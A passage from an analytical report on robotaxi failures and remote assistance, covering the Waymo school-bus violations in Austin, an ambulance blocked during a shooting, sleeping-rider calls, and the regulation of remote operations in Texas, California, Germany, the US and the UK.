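| Warning before the stops | About five hours | None reported |
| Worst reported delay | Ambulance held up for 40 minutes | Passenger's trip took nearly two hours |
| Service resumed | Next day in most areas | Partly, after four months |
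| Published explanation | Yes, without stop lengths | No |

In San Francisco, the cars worked and could reach their agents, but they sent more requests than the agents could answer. Extra agents would have shortened the delays, though reducing the number of requests would have helped more. In Wuhan, extra staff could have answered passengers' calls sooner but could not have guided the cars, because the connection was broken.

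Both cases also show how much the wording of a fleet-wide command matters. "Pull over and park" lets each car find a suitable place, so a car in an intersection or on a bridge can clear it first. "Stop" doesn't allow for this, and Baidu's engineers sent roughly that command in Wuhan if the unconfirmed account is right. A driving system that can refuse an agent's unsafe path should also be able to refuse, or at least postpone, an order to halt on an elevated road. The company can limit the damage further by sending any new command to a few cars and checking the result before sending it to the rest.

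Smith said a power cut could also take down the mobile network, and that he had not asked Waymo whether its cars have other means of communication. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. If the network failed too, the cars would face dark traffic signals and damaged roads without being able to reach remote agents, while ambulances behind them needed the same streets. Adding more agents would not help, so the cars would have to be able to get out of the way by themselves.

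## The Austin school-bus violations and a wrong answer from a remote agent

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In some cases the cars stopped correctly at first and then drove on. The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan, by contrast, had stood still when they should have moved.

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus).

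### From one video to 19 violations

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street next to a stopped bus, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, near children who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a media report prompted the agency to open an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar events had already happened.

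The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review its own recordings. All 519 of its buses have cameras that film illegal passing, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said none of the bus drivers had reported a Waymo car.

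By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district's lawyers reported the violations in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), and demanded that the company stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and refused.

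On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall 16 days later.

### The fault in the August software

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the violations to an interaction between an old feature and a new one. The cars' software is designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it forward to make room. The fix stops the software from putting making room for the bus ahead of the requirement to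 stay stopped.

Neither kind of onboard monitor described earlier would have helped much here. No component had failed, and a school bus at the kerb is a familiar sight, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes would probably not have raised an alert.

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. That leaves at least seven of the district's 19 violations unexplained. Some may never have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause. FOX 7 Austin dates the district's videos from the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the new software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations "since May 2025". Neither count includes a date for every event, but both suggest that Waymo's cars were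 sometimes passing stopped buses before the August release.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about the software. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the latest happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and some cars may not have had the update by then. But Waymo's reassurance was premature, since it came on the first day of the rollout.

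The later violations are harder to excuse. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

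The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the video of 19 December, in which an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo car that slows but does not fully stop. This looks different from the fault in the recall notice, where a car yields to the bus but sets off too early. Earlier that month the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The company called this data collection on "light patterns and conditions", which suggests it also doubted how well its cars recognised the signals.

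Waymo claimed "material improvement" since the update, but Austin's figures can't confirm this for the first two months. Waymo's cars committed six violations between the end of the rollout and 14 January, a period with just over five school weeks after allowing for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. The old rate of 1.5 a week would give about eight violations over that time, and even if the rate had not changed, six or fewer would occur by chance about one time in three. Waymo may have had better evidence, such as the number of stopped buses its cars had encountered, but it has not published that number.

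The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026 and later added a 25 March violation to it, as Talk1370 (2026) reported. Waymo claims to have had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that count is complete, it is far better evidence of progress than the winter figures, because it covers several months of school. But a citation requires someone to record and pursue the violation, and most school districts are less well equipped to do that than Austin's.

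On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified came after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced how often violations happened, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it and Waymo's fleet was growing. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for either period because the total is withheld from the agency's public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

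### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The November update could not have fixed the cause of the violation on 12 January 2026. The facts come from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no barrier separating opposing traffic, and a 35 mph speed limit. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car heading east in the lane nearest the middle of the road was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

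Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent an assistance request that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

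The NTSB has not published how long the agent took to answer, what the video looked like, or the software's confidence level before it requested help. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's conclusions, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The design that let the car proceed after one wrong answer may turn out to matter as much as the agent's error.

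### Why the car accepted the answer

A Waymo car's check on an agent's advice works best against obstacles, and on East Oltorf Street the lane ahead was presumably clear. The check would have correctly found that the car could pass the bus without hitting anything at that moment, and allowed it. The car needed to wait because of a legal rule that protects a child who might step out a second later. That rule applied only if the bus's signals were active, and the car had just referred that question to the remote agent. When the agent wrongly answered "No", the rule no longer gave the car a reason to wait.

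Latency and the foreign licences of some agents, which Senator Markey's office has raised as risks in Waymo's remote assistance, don't convincingly explain this error. The agent was in the United States, and the car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made little difference. The question was about what the agent could see, and recognising a stop arm doesn't require knowledge of Texas law.

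The car could have treated the answer as evidence instead of a verdict. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that the signals are active, and that agents give the wrong answer to this question a fraction *e* of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *e*/(1 − *e*)

The table assumes that agents are wrong 2% of the time, which is not a measured rate.

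| Software's estimate before asking | Chance that signals are active after one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |

A car that was 95% sure and then accepted one agent's "No" would break the law more than a quarter of the time. Asking a second agent would help a great deal, but only if that agent judges the scene independently. Two agents who see the same blurred image may make the same mistake, and a second agent who can read the first answer may just agree with it.

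The two possible errors also differ greatly in severity. Waiting needlessly for a bus usually delays traffic for a minute or so, while moving too early could kill a child. A sensible threshold for driving on would therefore require the chance of moving too early to be far below 1%, and a single "No" doesn't bring it that low in any row of the table.

### Why a competent person might answer "No"

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent could not see any lights. The car treated "no" as permission to go in all three cases.

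People also tend to answer "no" when they have overlooked something. With this wording, an agent who glanced at the video and missed the stop arm would release the car. If the prompt had been "Has the bus folded in its stop arms?", the same oversight would probably have kept the car stopped, because the agent would need to see the folded arms before answering "yes". An "I can't tell" option would also help if it kept the car stopped.

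Flashing lights are especially easy to misread on video. A light that is on half the time has an even chance of appearing off in a single frozen frame. The agents can rewind the recording to see the flashing, but that takes time, and Waymo scores them on speed as well as correctness. The extended arms should still have been visible, unless distance, glare or a passing car hid them.

Research in other settings suggests two more reasons for mistakes. One is that people become worse at noticing things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search crowded pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If most of the school buses that Waymo's agents assess are parked or have their lights off, the agents may come to expect the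 answer "No".

People also check a machine less carefully once it has behaved consistently. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored a set of gauges for faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82% when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed the same. An agent who has seen thousands of cars behave sensibly may assume that a car would not drive past a loading bus.

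Neither experiment involved remote agents, and a prompt that names the school bus directs attention better than an open-ended search does. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often Waymo's agents err. Waymo could measure this by inserting recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' queue and varying the prompt's wording, the time allowed and the share of buses with active signals. It doesn't appear to have published such a test.

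### From a pattern to a recall

Austin's school district found the pattern, which no single bus driver had noticed, by sorting citations by vehicle owner, a basic form of fleet-level monitoring. When a bus camera films a suspected violation, the footage goes to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the cases that don't seem to break Texas law. The district's police review the rest and mail citations to the vehicles' registered owners.

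The cameras also skew the comparison between the cities. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody catching a violation as it happens. Austin's much higher count therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars behaved worse there.

Waymo was monitoring its cars too. Its recall filing gives these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Field monitoring picks up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed its stop arm |
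| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders a software change outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | After validation, Waymo installs the change in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board reviews the problem, including how often human drivers do the same, and decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

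The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. The committee made its decision after 38 of those days, so recognising and explaining the pattern took about twice as long as validating and installing the fix.

The filing doesn't show how much outsiders sped this up. Its first event has the same date as the Atlanta video, but a car that slowed to 5 mph doesn't quite match one that stopped and drove around a bus, so these may be two events. Waymo also doesn't give the day in October when its engineers found the cause, so they could have found it before or after NHTSA opened its inquiry, which the filing's chronology omits. By contrast, the chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, for an earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains, begins with a federal inquiry.

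A company can look for such events in its own recordings by searching the logs for every car that passed a school bus with its stop arm out. This would find violations caused by the fault in the August software, which made cars move off although they had detected the bus. It would miss cases where the car never recognised the signals, because the log would contain no stop arm. To find those, the company needs a second detector that doesn't share the first one's mistakes. This could be one of the vision-language models that are too slow to use in a moving car.

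Wrong answers from agents should be easier to find, because a car usually gets a better view after it sets off. On 12 January, the car drove past the extended stop arms with its cameras running. Software could compare each answer with what the car recorded over the next few seconds and send the mismatches to a reviewer. This would also provide a measured error rate to replace the one assumed in the calculation above.

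NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the missing information. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, when the car requested help, and how often each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance and how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface. Waymo's answers don't appear to be public.

### Why the first fix was not enough

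Waymo most likely fixed only one of several causes. The update dealt with cars that moved off to avoid holding up a bus. It would not have helped a car that failed to recognise the bus's signals, and it could not correct a remote agent who misread them. The violations before the August release fit this explanation, as does the car that never fully stopped on 19 December. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo has not described. NHTSA's new query is meant to establish what caused the later violations, and the NTSB's investigation could take until 2027 or 2028.

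Koopman asks whether the violations were new in autumn 2025 or had been going on unnoticed, and considers both possibilities bad. If they were old, either Waymo's monitoring had missed them or the company had not acted. If they were new, a software release had made the cars worse and validation had not caught it, so the millions of miles driven with earlier versions were a poor guide to how the new one would drive. Waymo's filing supports the view that the fault it recalled was new, while the Atlanta count may indicate that other faults were older.

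### Whether to keep driving in the meantime

Waymo kept its cars running at school-bus hours while it worked on the problem. But in 2026, when its cars were entering closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving before it had a remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the construction-zone recall. The company lost some longer trips by leaving the freeways, whereas granting the district's request would have closed the Austin service for more than eight hours every school day.

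The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended its decision by saying he was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 citations, 24 of them to Waymo, or about one in 290. If Waymo's cars made up one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin, they were about as law-abiding as everyone else, but if they made up one in 2,900, Koopman is right. Knowing Waymo's share of those encounters would settle the question, and Waymo could work it out much more easily than anyone outside the company. It needs that number to support a claim that its cars outperform human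 drivers.

Pickford instead pointed out that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo kept getting them. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. If 7,000 citations fell at random on half a million drivers, fewer than 1% of those cited would get a second one, even if nobody learned anything. Waymo also runs many cars under one name, so it was more likely than a single driver to be cited again. Pickford's complaint still has merit. All of Waymo's cars run the same software, so the company should be able to correct all of them once it understands one violation well.

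Waymo had options between shutting down for eight hours a day and carrying on as before. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route the cars away from buses. Waymo could also have made its cars wait at any stopped school bus until their own sensors detected that the stop arms had folded in, and prevented remote agents from releasing them sooner. A car would then occasionally get stuck facing a bus that had broken down with its lights on, and someone would have to go and move the car.

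## Emergency scenes and the rules on intervention in Texas, California and Germany

Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district around West 6th Street. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn, stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Seven weeks earlier, a remote agent's wrong answer had sent another Waymo car in Austin past a loading school bus.

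A bystander filmed nearly two minutes of what followed. The times below come from Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*.

| Time in the video | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The car is already sideways, with the ambulance behind it and people shouting at it to go |
| About 30 s | A police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 1 min | The officer gets into the driver's seat |
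| Nearly 2 min | The officer has switched off the driving system and drives the car into a parking garage |

Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes, so the car may have stood there for up to a minute before filming began. The ambulance crew looked for another route. Emergency officials said the blockage didn't significantly hinder the response, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). They are probably right, though nobody has published how much time the detour added.

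The officer followed the procedure and it worked, but it took the officer away from a mass shooting for about a minute and a half. After reaching Waymo and getting into the car, the officer still needed about a minute to switch it to manual control and drive it away.

No remote agent freed the car. Waymo's agents respond to requests from its cars, and it isn't public whether this car sent one. Axios reports that the car got stuck trying to do two things at once. A car in that state may still be evaluating its options and not detect that it needs help. Software in the operations centre could raise the alert instead, for example when a car has been stopped across a road for ten seconds with a siren close by. Sirens are rare enough that this alert would cause far fewer false alarms than a general detector of unfamiliar scenes.

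### What a police officer or firefighter can do

Robotaxi companies publish guides that tell emergency crews how to deal with their cars. The guides generally offer four options.

The first step is usually to call the company's hotline, which the Austin officer reached through the QR code. The hotline helps only if the company answers quickly, and during the San Francisco blackout Waymo once took almost an hour to answer. A responder beside the car may also be able to talk to an agent through its microphones and speakers. The agent can see the car's surroundings on camera and so can understand an instruction such as "back up to the hydrant".

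The company can also reroute its cars, which keeps more of them from arriving at the scene but doesn't free one that is already stuck there. KSAT reports that San Antonio's police and fire departments have a quick-reference guide that covers how to direct driverless cars away from an incident.

The last option is to drive the car manually, as in Austin. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, told KSAT that officers had no way of doing this four years earlier. But some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, announced in *SAE ATS Keynote* that the agency had exempted Zoox from federal equipment rules so that it can carry paying passengers in a vehicle without manual controls. Leh (2026) reports in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that Tesla's Cybercab has no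 steering wheel or pedals either, and that Austin's crews had to train for it separately.

If one of these vehicles blocks an ambulance, the crew depends on remote staff or a tow truck. Tesla's agents can drive a car away at up to 10 mph. Zoox's agents can only suggest a path, so a Zoox vehicle whose software has failed may have to stay there until someone tows it.

Each company also has its own procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants a single one. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) that a firefighter with four minutes to get to a call won't look up which company and model is in the way. This seems the easiest improvement to make, because the companies would only have to change where they put a label and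 a door release and what happens when somebody uses them, not how their cars drive.

Training was also uneven. When the Austin shooting happened, Waymo had just launched in Dallas, where officials were still working out their procedures. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that in late May a driverless car in Dallas delayed fire engines heading to a fatal gas explosion by more than three minutes. Its account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether better training would have helped.

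### Calls about sleeping riders

Emergency crews also get called to robotaxis that aren't obstructing anyone. When a rider doesn't get out at the end of a trip, an agent speaks through the car's speakers and checks the interior cameras. The agent can't shake the rider's shoulder as a taxi driver would, and company rules often require the agent to call 911 if the rider still doesn't respond.

Austin's crews call these cases "sleepers". Roger Patterson of the county's emergency medical service told the Los Angeles Times that they had 99 in Waymo's first nine months in the city. About 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, but San Francisco hasn't confirmed this, and the companies don't publish figures.

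False alarms like these are hard to reduce by raising the threshold for calling, because the rare real emergency may be a heart attack or an overdose. If the agent can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send a large response. If each call tied up one crew for half an hour, 99 calls over nine months would take about 50 hours. That is a small part of a city's ambulance work, but the number of calls will rise as the fleet grows, and calls about sleeping riders probably come at the same late hours as many other emergencies.

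The current procedure is also slow for the few riders who are ill. When firefighters woke the Los Angeles passenger who had dozed off after a party, his six-minute trip had been over for nearly an hour, far longer than someone whose heart had stopped would have survived.

Better information would help with both problems. Some carmakers fit radar that detects the breathing of a child left on the back seat. If a robotaxi had it, an agent could call 911 at once for a rider who wasn't breathing and keep trying to wake one who was. Breathing doesn't rule out an overdose, so the agent would still need a time limit on trying to wake the rider. The company could also send its own staff to wake people, at its own expense.

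Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, says local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated driving. Many American cities charge the owners of burglar alarms for repeated false calls, and could in principle charge fleet operators for theirs. The fee would have to be low enough that no agent hesitates to call about a rider who may be dying.

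### Texas: a licence and a plan

Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017, so Austin could log problems and train its crews but could not set conditions. The city recorded 230 issues from 2023 to March 2026, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that did not follow police directions.

Since the end of May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before its driverless cars may carry passengers. According to KSAT, the company must certify in writing that the cars can obey traffic law, and submit a plan for how emergency crews should interact with them. Senate Bill 2807 requires the plan to cover how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the cars are running, how to tell whether a car is driving itself, and how to remove it from the road. The cars must be able to reach a minimal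 risk condition if the driving system fails. The department can restrict or suspend an authorisation if it finds that a company's vehicles endanger the public.

Companies must also take part in a public engagement portal, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

Lawmakers ordered these rules in 2025, months before the shooting, although some coverage, such as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), presents them as a response to the blocked ambulance. The timing explains why the rules are a poor fit for what went wrong there. In Austin, Waymo already had a responder guide, a QR code and trained police, but its car still blocked the road.

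The weakness of the Texas approach is that it requires documents but sets few measurable duties. A specialist must be available, but the statute sets no time limit for that person to answer and no qualifications for remote agents. Companies also certify for themselves that their cars can obey the law. Waymo could presumably have signed such a statement in good faith in August 2025, shortly before its cars began driving past school buses.

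In return, the rules are quick to apply, and the power to suspend gives the state some leverage after a failure. Companies can also change their methods without asking permission, which matters if remote assistance is very different in three years.

### California: deadlines and reports

California's DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, its largest update since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The regulations carry out Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law on traffic violations by driverless cars. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

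The act requires each company to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and to fit every car with a two-way voice link. Staff must respond within 30 seconds. Responders must also have access to a manual override, and companies must update their interaction plans every year.

A 30-second limit would be far shorter than the worst delay in the San Francisco blackout. It would have changed little in Austin, where the officer was in the car about 30 seconds after scanning the code. The override matters more in a case like that, and the rule would be stronger if it limited the time from first contact until the car moves.

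#### Orders to clear an area

In California, local emergency officials can now send companies an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. If its cars violate the order, the California DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may leave later. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of an "avoidance area" to match the 2024 act, which requires the company to "issue direction" to its fleet. Some commenters had complained that the draft went further than the act.

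A car at 20 mph covers more than a kilometre in two minutes, so it could reach the scene before the company has to act. The blockage in Austin lasted less than three minutes, and somebody would first have had to draw the area and send the order. The power is better suited to long incidents, such as a wildfire, a large building fire or the hours after an earthquake. It also depends on a working data connection to the cars, which an earthquake might cut.

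At least the order tells cars to leave, which is safer than the bare "stop" that Baidu's engineers may have sent in Wuhan.

#### Remote staff and lost connections

California sets standards for the licences, permits and training of remote drivers and remote assistants. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to commercial services as well as tests. By regulating who may do this work, California has in effect rejected the assumption in the industry's guide that remote assistance can't perform safety-critical functions.

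To get a commercial permit for cars without a driver, a company must also show how it watches over them. Article 3.8 requires:

- continuous monitoring of each vehicle and its communication link, using a backup network
- a description of what the car does if the link fails or gets worse
- a description of who does what once a car has reached a minimal risk condition
- photographs of the screens, joysticks, keyboards or other controls that remote staff use

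Requiring photographs is clever because a steering wheel on a desk shows that someone there can drive the vehicles remotely, whatever the company calls its staff.

Under Article 3.8, a company must also explain how its car will stop safely after a failure, which includes moving a safe distance out of traffic "to the extent practicable". The article doesn't ban stopping in lane, but a company whose cars always do so would have to explain why nothing better was practicable. A company using the standard Autoware configuration, which has pull-over switched off, would need to give some justification.

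An extra rule for driverless trucks requires the remote agent to follow directions from police or road workers who send the truck on a detour. If the truck might exceed a height, length or weight limit on the detour, it must park legally while staff check the route, and they can't rely only on an ordinary mapping app. In effect, the remote agent takes over the parts of a trucker's job other than steering.

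#### Notices and immobilised cars

When a driverless car commits a moving violation, police can issue the company a Notice of AV Noncompliance. The notice carries no automatic fine, though news reports often call it a ticket. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman was more concerned with what happens after a notice is issued. He said a fine of several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a large company, and that simply keeping a tally of violations might be enough to motivate it.

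Austin's school-bus citations support him. The school district's police said Waymo paid each one on time, but the violations continued. The list of citations was more useful than the fines because it revealed the pattern of violations.

The California DMV can now act on such a pattern without shutting a service down. It can limit a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather. These limits make more sense than a full suspension when a fault appears only in rain or only on freeways.

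Companies must also report system failures, hard braking, vehicle immobilisations and miles driven. An applicant for a commercial permit must summarise every immobilisation in the previous 12 months. The department can use these figures to track immobilisations per mile over time. The reports may still miss much of the remote work, since a car that an agent frees after a few seconds might never count as immobilised. A low rate could therefore result from capable software or from frequent help by remote agents.

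### Germany: the technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The law creates a legal role for remote staff, the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a natural person, not software or a department. They can deactivate a vehicle during a trip and approve manoeuvres, but don't have to watch it constantly.

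The law sets out the exchange between vehicle and supervisor in some detail. Suppose a delivery van blocks a street and the only way around it crosses a solid line:

1. The vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it puts itself in a minimal risk condition, stopped in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as crossing the line, and sends the data needed to judge it.
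3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and approves it only if it won't endanger traffic.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

For some other problems, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and reject it if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when it signals that this is necessary, respond to reports about its condition, and contact the passengers immediately once it has stopped in a minimal risk condition. In Wuhan, one passenger waited about half an hour before getting even a recorded message.

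A 2022 ordinance also requires supervisors to have a driving licence and a technical background, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's training. The manufacturer must offer training on how the vehicle works. These formal requirements are much stricter than Waymo's and make each supervisor more expensive, but it isn't clear that they lead to better answers. An engineer would understand a message about a failed sensor sooner than most people, but the agent who misjudged the Austin school bus needed to notice a stop arm, which doesn't require a degree.

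The rule on responsibility is more useful. The law describes what the supervisor must judge before approving a manoeuvre, much like the "decider" in Koopman's account, and compulsory insurance covers the supervisor's liability. A person injured after a bad approval would not first have to argue about whether the remote agent was a driver.

#### If nobody answers

In Germany, a vehicle must stop before the supervisor approves anything, so it stays where it is if it gets no answer. It must also put itself in a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor.

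The duty to stop protects against a car driving on without help it needs. But it applies to every vehicle in a fleet, so a failed central server could halt many of them at once, as may have happened in Wuhan. The consequences would then depend largely on how "safest place possible" is interpreted, and on how long a vehicle's design and approval let it keep driving to reach such a place.

The same gap appears when an ambulance is stuck behind the vehicle. The supervisor could approve an unusual manoeuvre, such as mounting the pavement to make room, and German law is clearer than American law about who may give that approval. But it doesn't specify how many seconds the supervisor has to respond or how many vehicles one supervisor may cover.

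#### A record of every approval

In Germany, the vehicle's registered keeper must store data about interventions, including the number and times of approved manoeuvres, commands sent from outside, and measurements of the connection such as latency. The keeper must give the data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request, although this doesn't make it public. Seven American companies refused to give a senator comparable figures.

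Direct remote driving falls under a separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial. A company using Tesla's methods would therefore have to comply with two sets of rules.

| | Texas | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for approval | Company's written certification and responder plan | Test mileage, safety case and DMV review | Approval of the vehicle and of its operating area |
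| Remote staff | No qualifications in the 2025 act | Licence, permit and training standards | Technical qualification and driving licence |
| Time to answer responders | Specialist must be available | 30 seconds | No fixed time |
| Order to clear an area | None in the 2025 act | Company must instruct its cars within two minutes | None in the 2021 law |
| Lost connection | Covered only by the general duty to stop safely after a failure | Company must describe its backups and response | Vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition |
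| Record of interventions | Recording device in the vehicle | Reports of immobilisations and system failures | Time of every approved manoeuvre |

California has the clearest duties towards people at the scene, while Germany has the clearest duties for the remote operator. A combination of the two would be better than either alone. Germany could adopt California's 30-second rule, and California could adopt Germany's record of approvals.

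### No American federal standard

US federal law sets no standard for remote operations, including who may do the work, how quickly they must answer or how many vehicles each may support. NHTSA's current guidance on driverless vehicles is voluntary and dates from 2017. Morrison says new draft chapters will cover remote assistance and emergency responders, with a year for public comment, but the new guidance won't bind companies either. NHTSA is also working with SAE International on driving tests for automated vehicles, which could later support a binding standard on how well the vehicles drive.

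NHTSA does have some power over individual companies. Zoox's exemption comes with an "operational authorization", a set of operating conditions that the agency can tailor and change. NHTSA could eventually use such conditions to set federal rules on remote staff, but only for vehicles that need an exemption. A Waymo car with a steering wheel and pedals doesn't need one for its controls.

NHTSA can also order recalls, and it threatened to do so in a letter to developers on 8 July 2026. The agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that a human driver who got in the way like this could be fined or jailed. The letter named no company, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies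 fix first responder interference* suggests that the details pointed to Waymo.

In its letter, NHTSA rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use for a design that falls short although no part has broken. The wording matters because a company can dismiss a freak event more easily than a design shortcoming, which can justify a recall. Developers had until the end of July to meet the agency and present their solutions.

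### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its system still depends on further regulations. The government has been aiming for full operation in the second half of 2027, with permits for early passenger services from 2026. For trips with nobody in charge on board, the act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This makes monitoring a company's legal duty, whereas Germany assigns specific tasks to a person. The details that matter most here, such as staffing, training and response times, belong in the operator-licensing rules. Until those rules are in force, the act can't be compared with California's deadlines.

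### The United Nations

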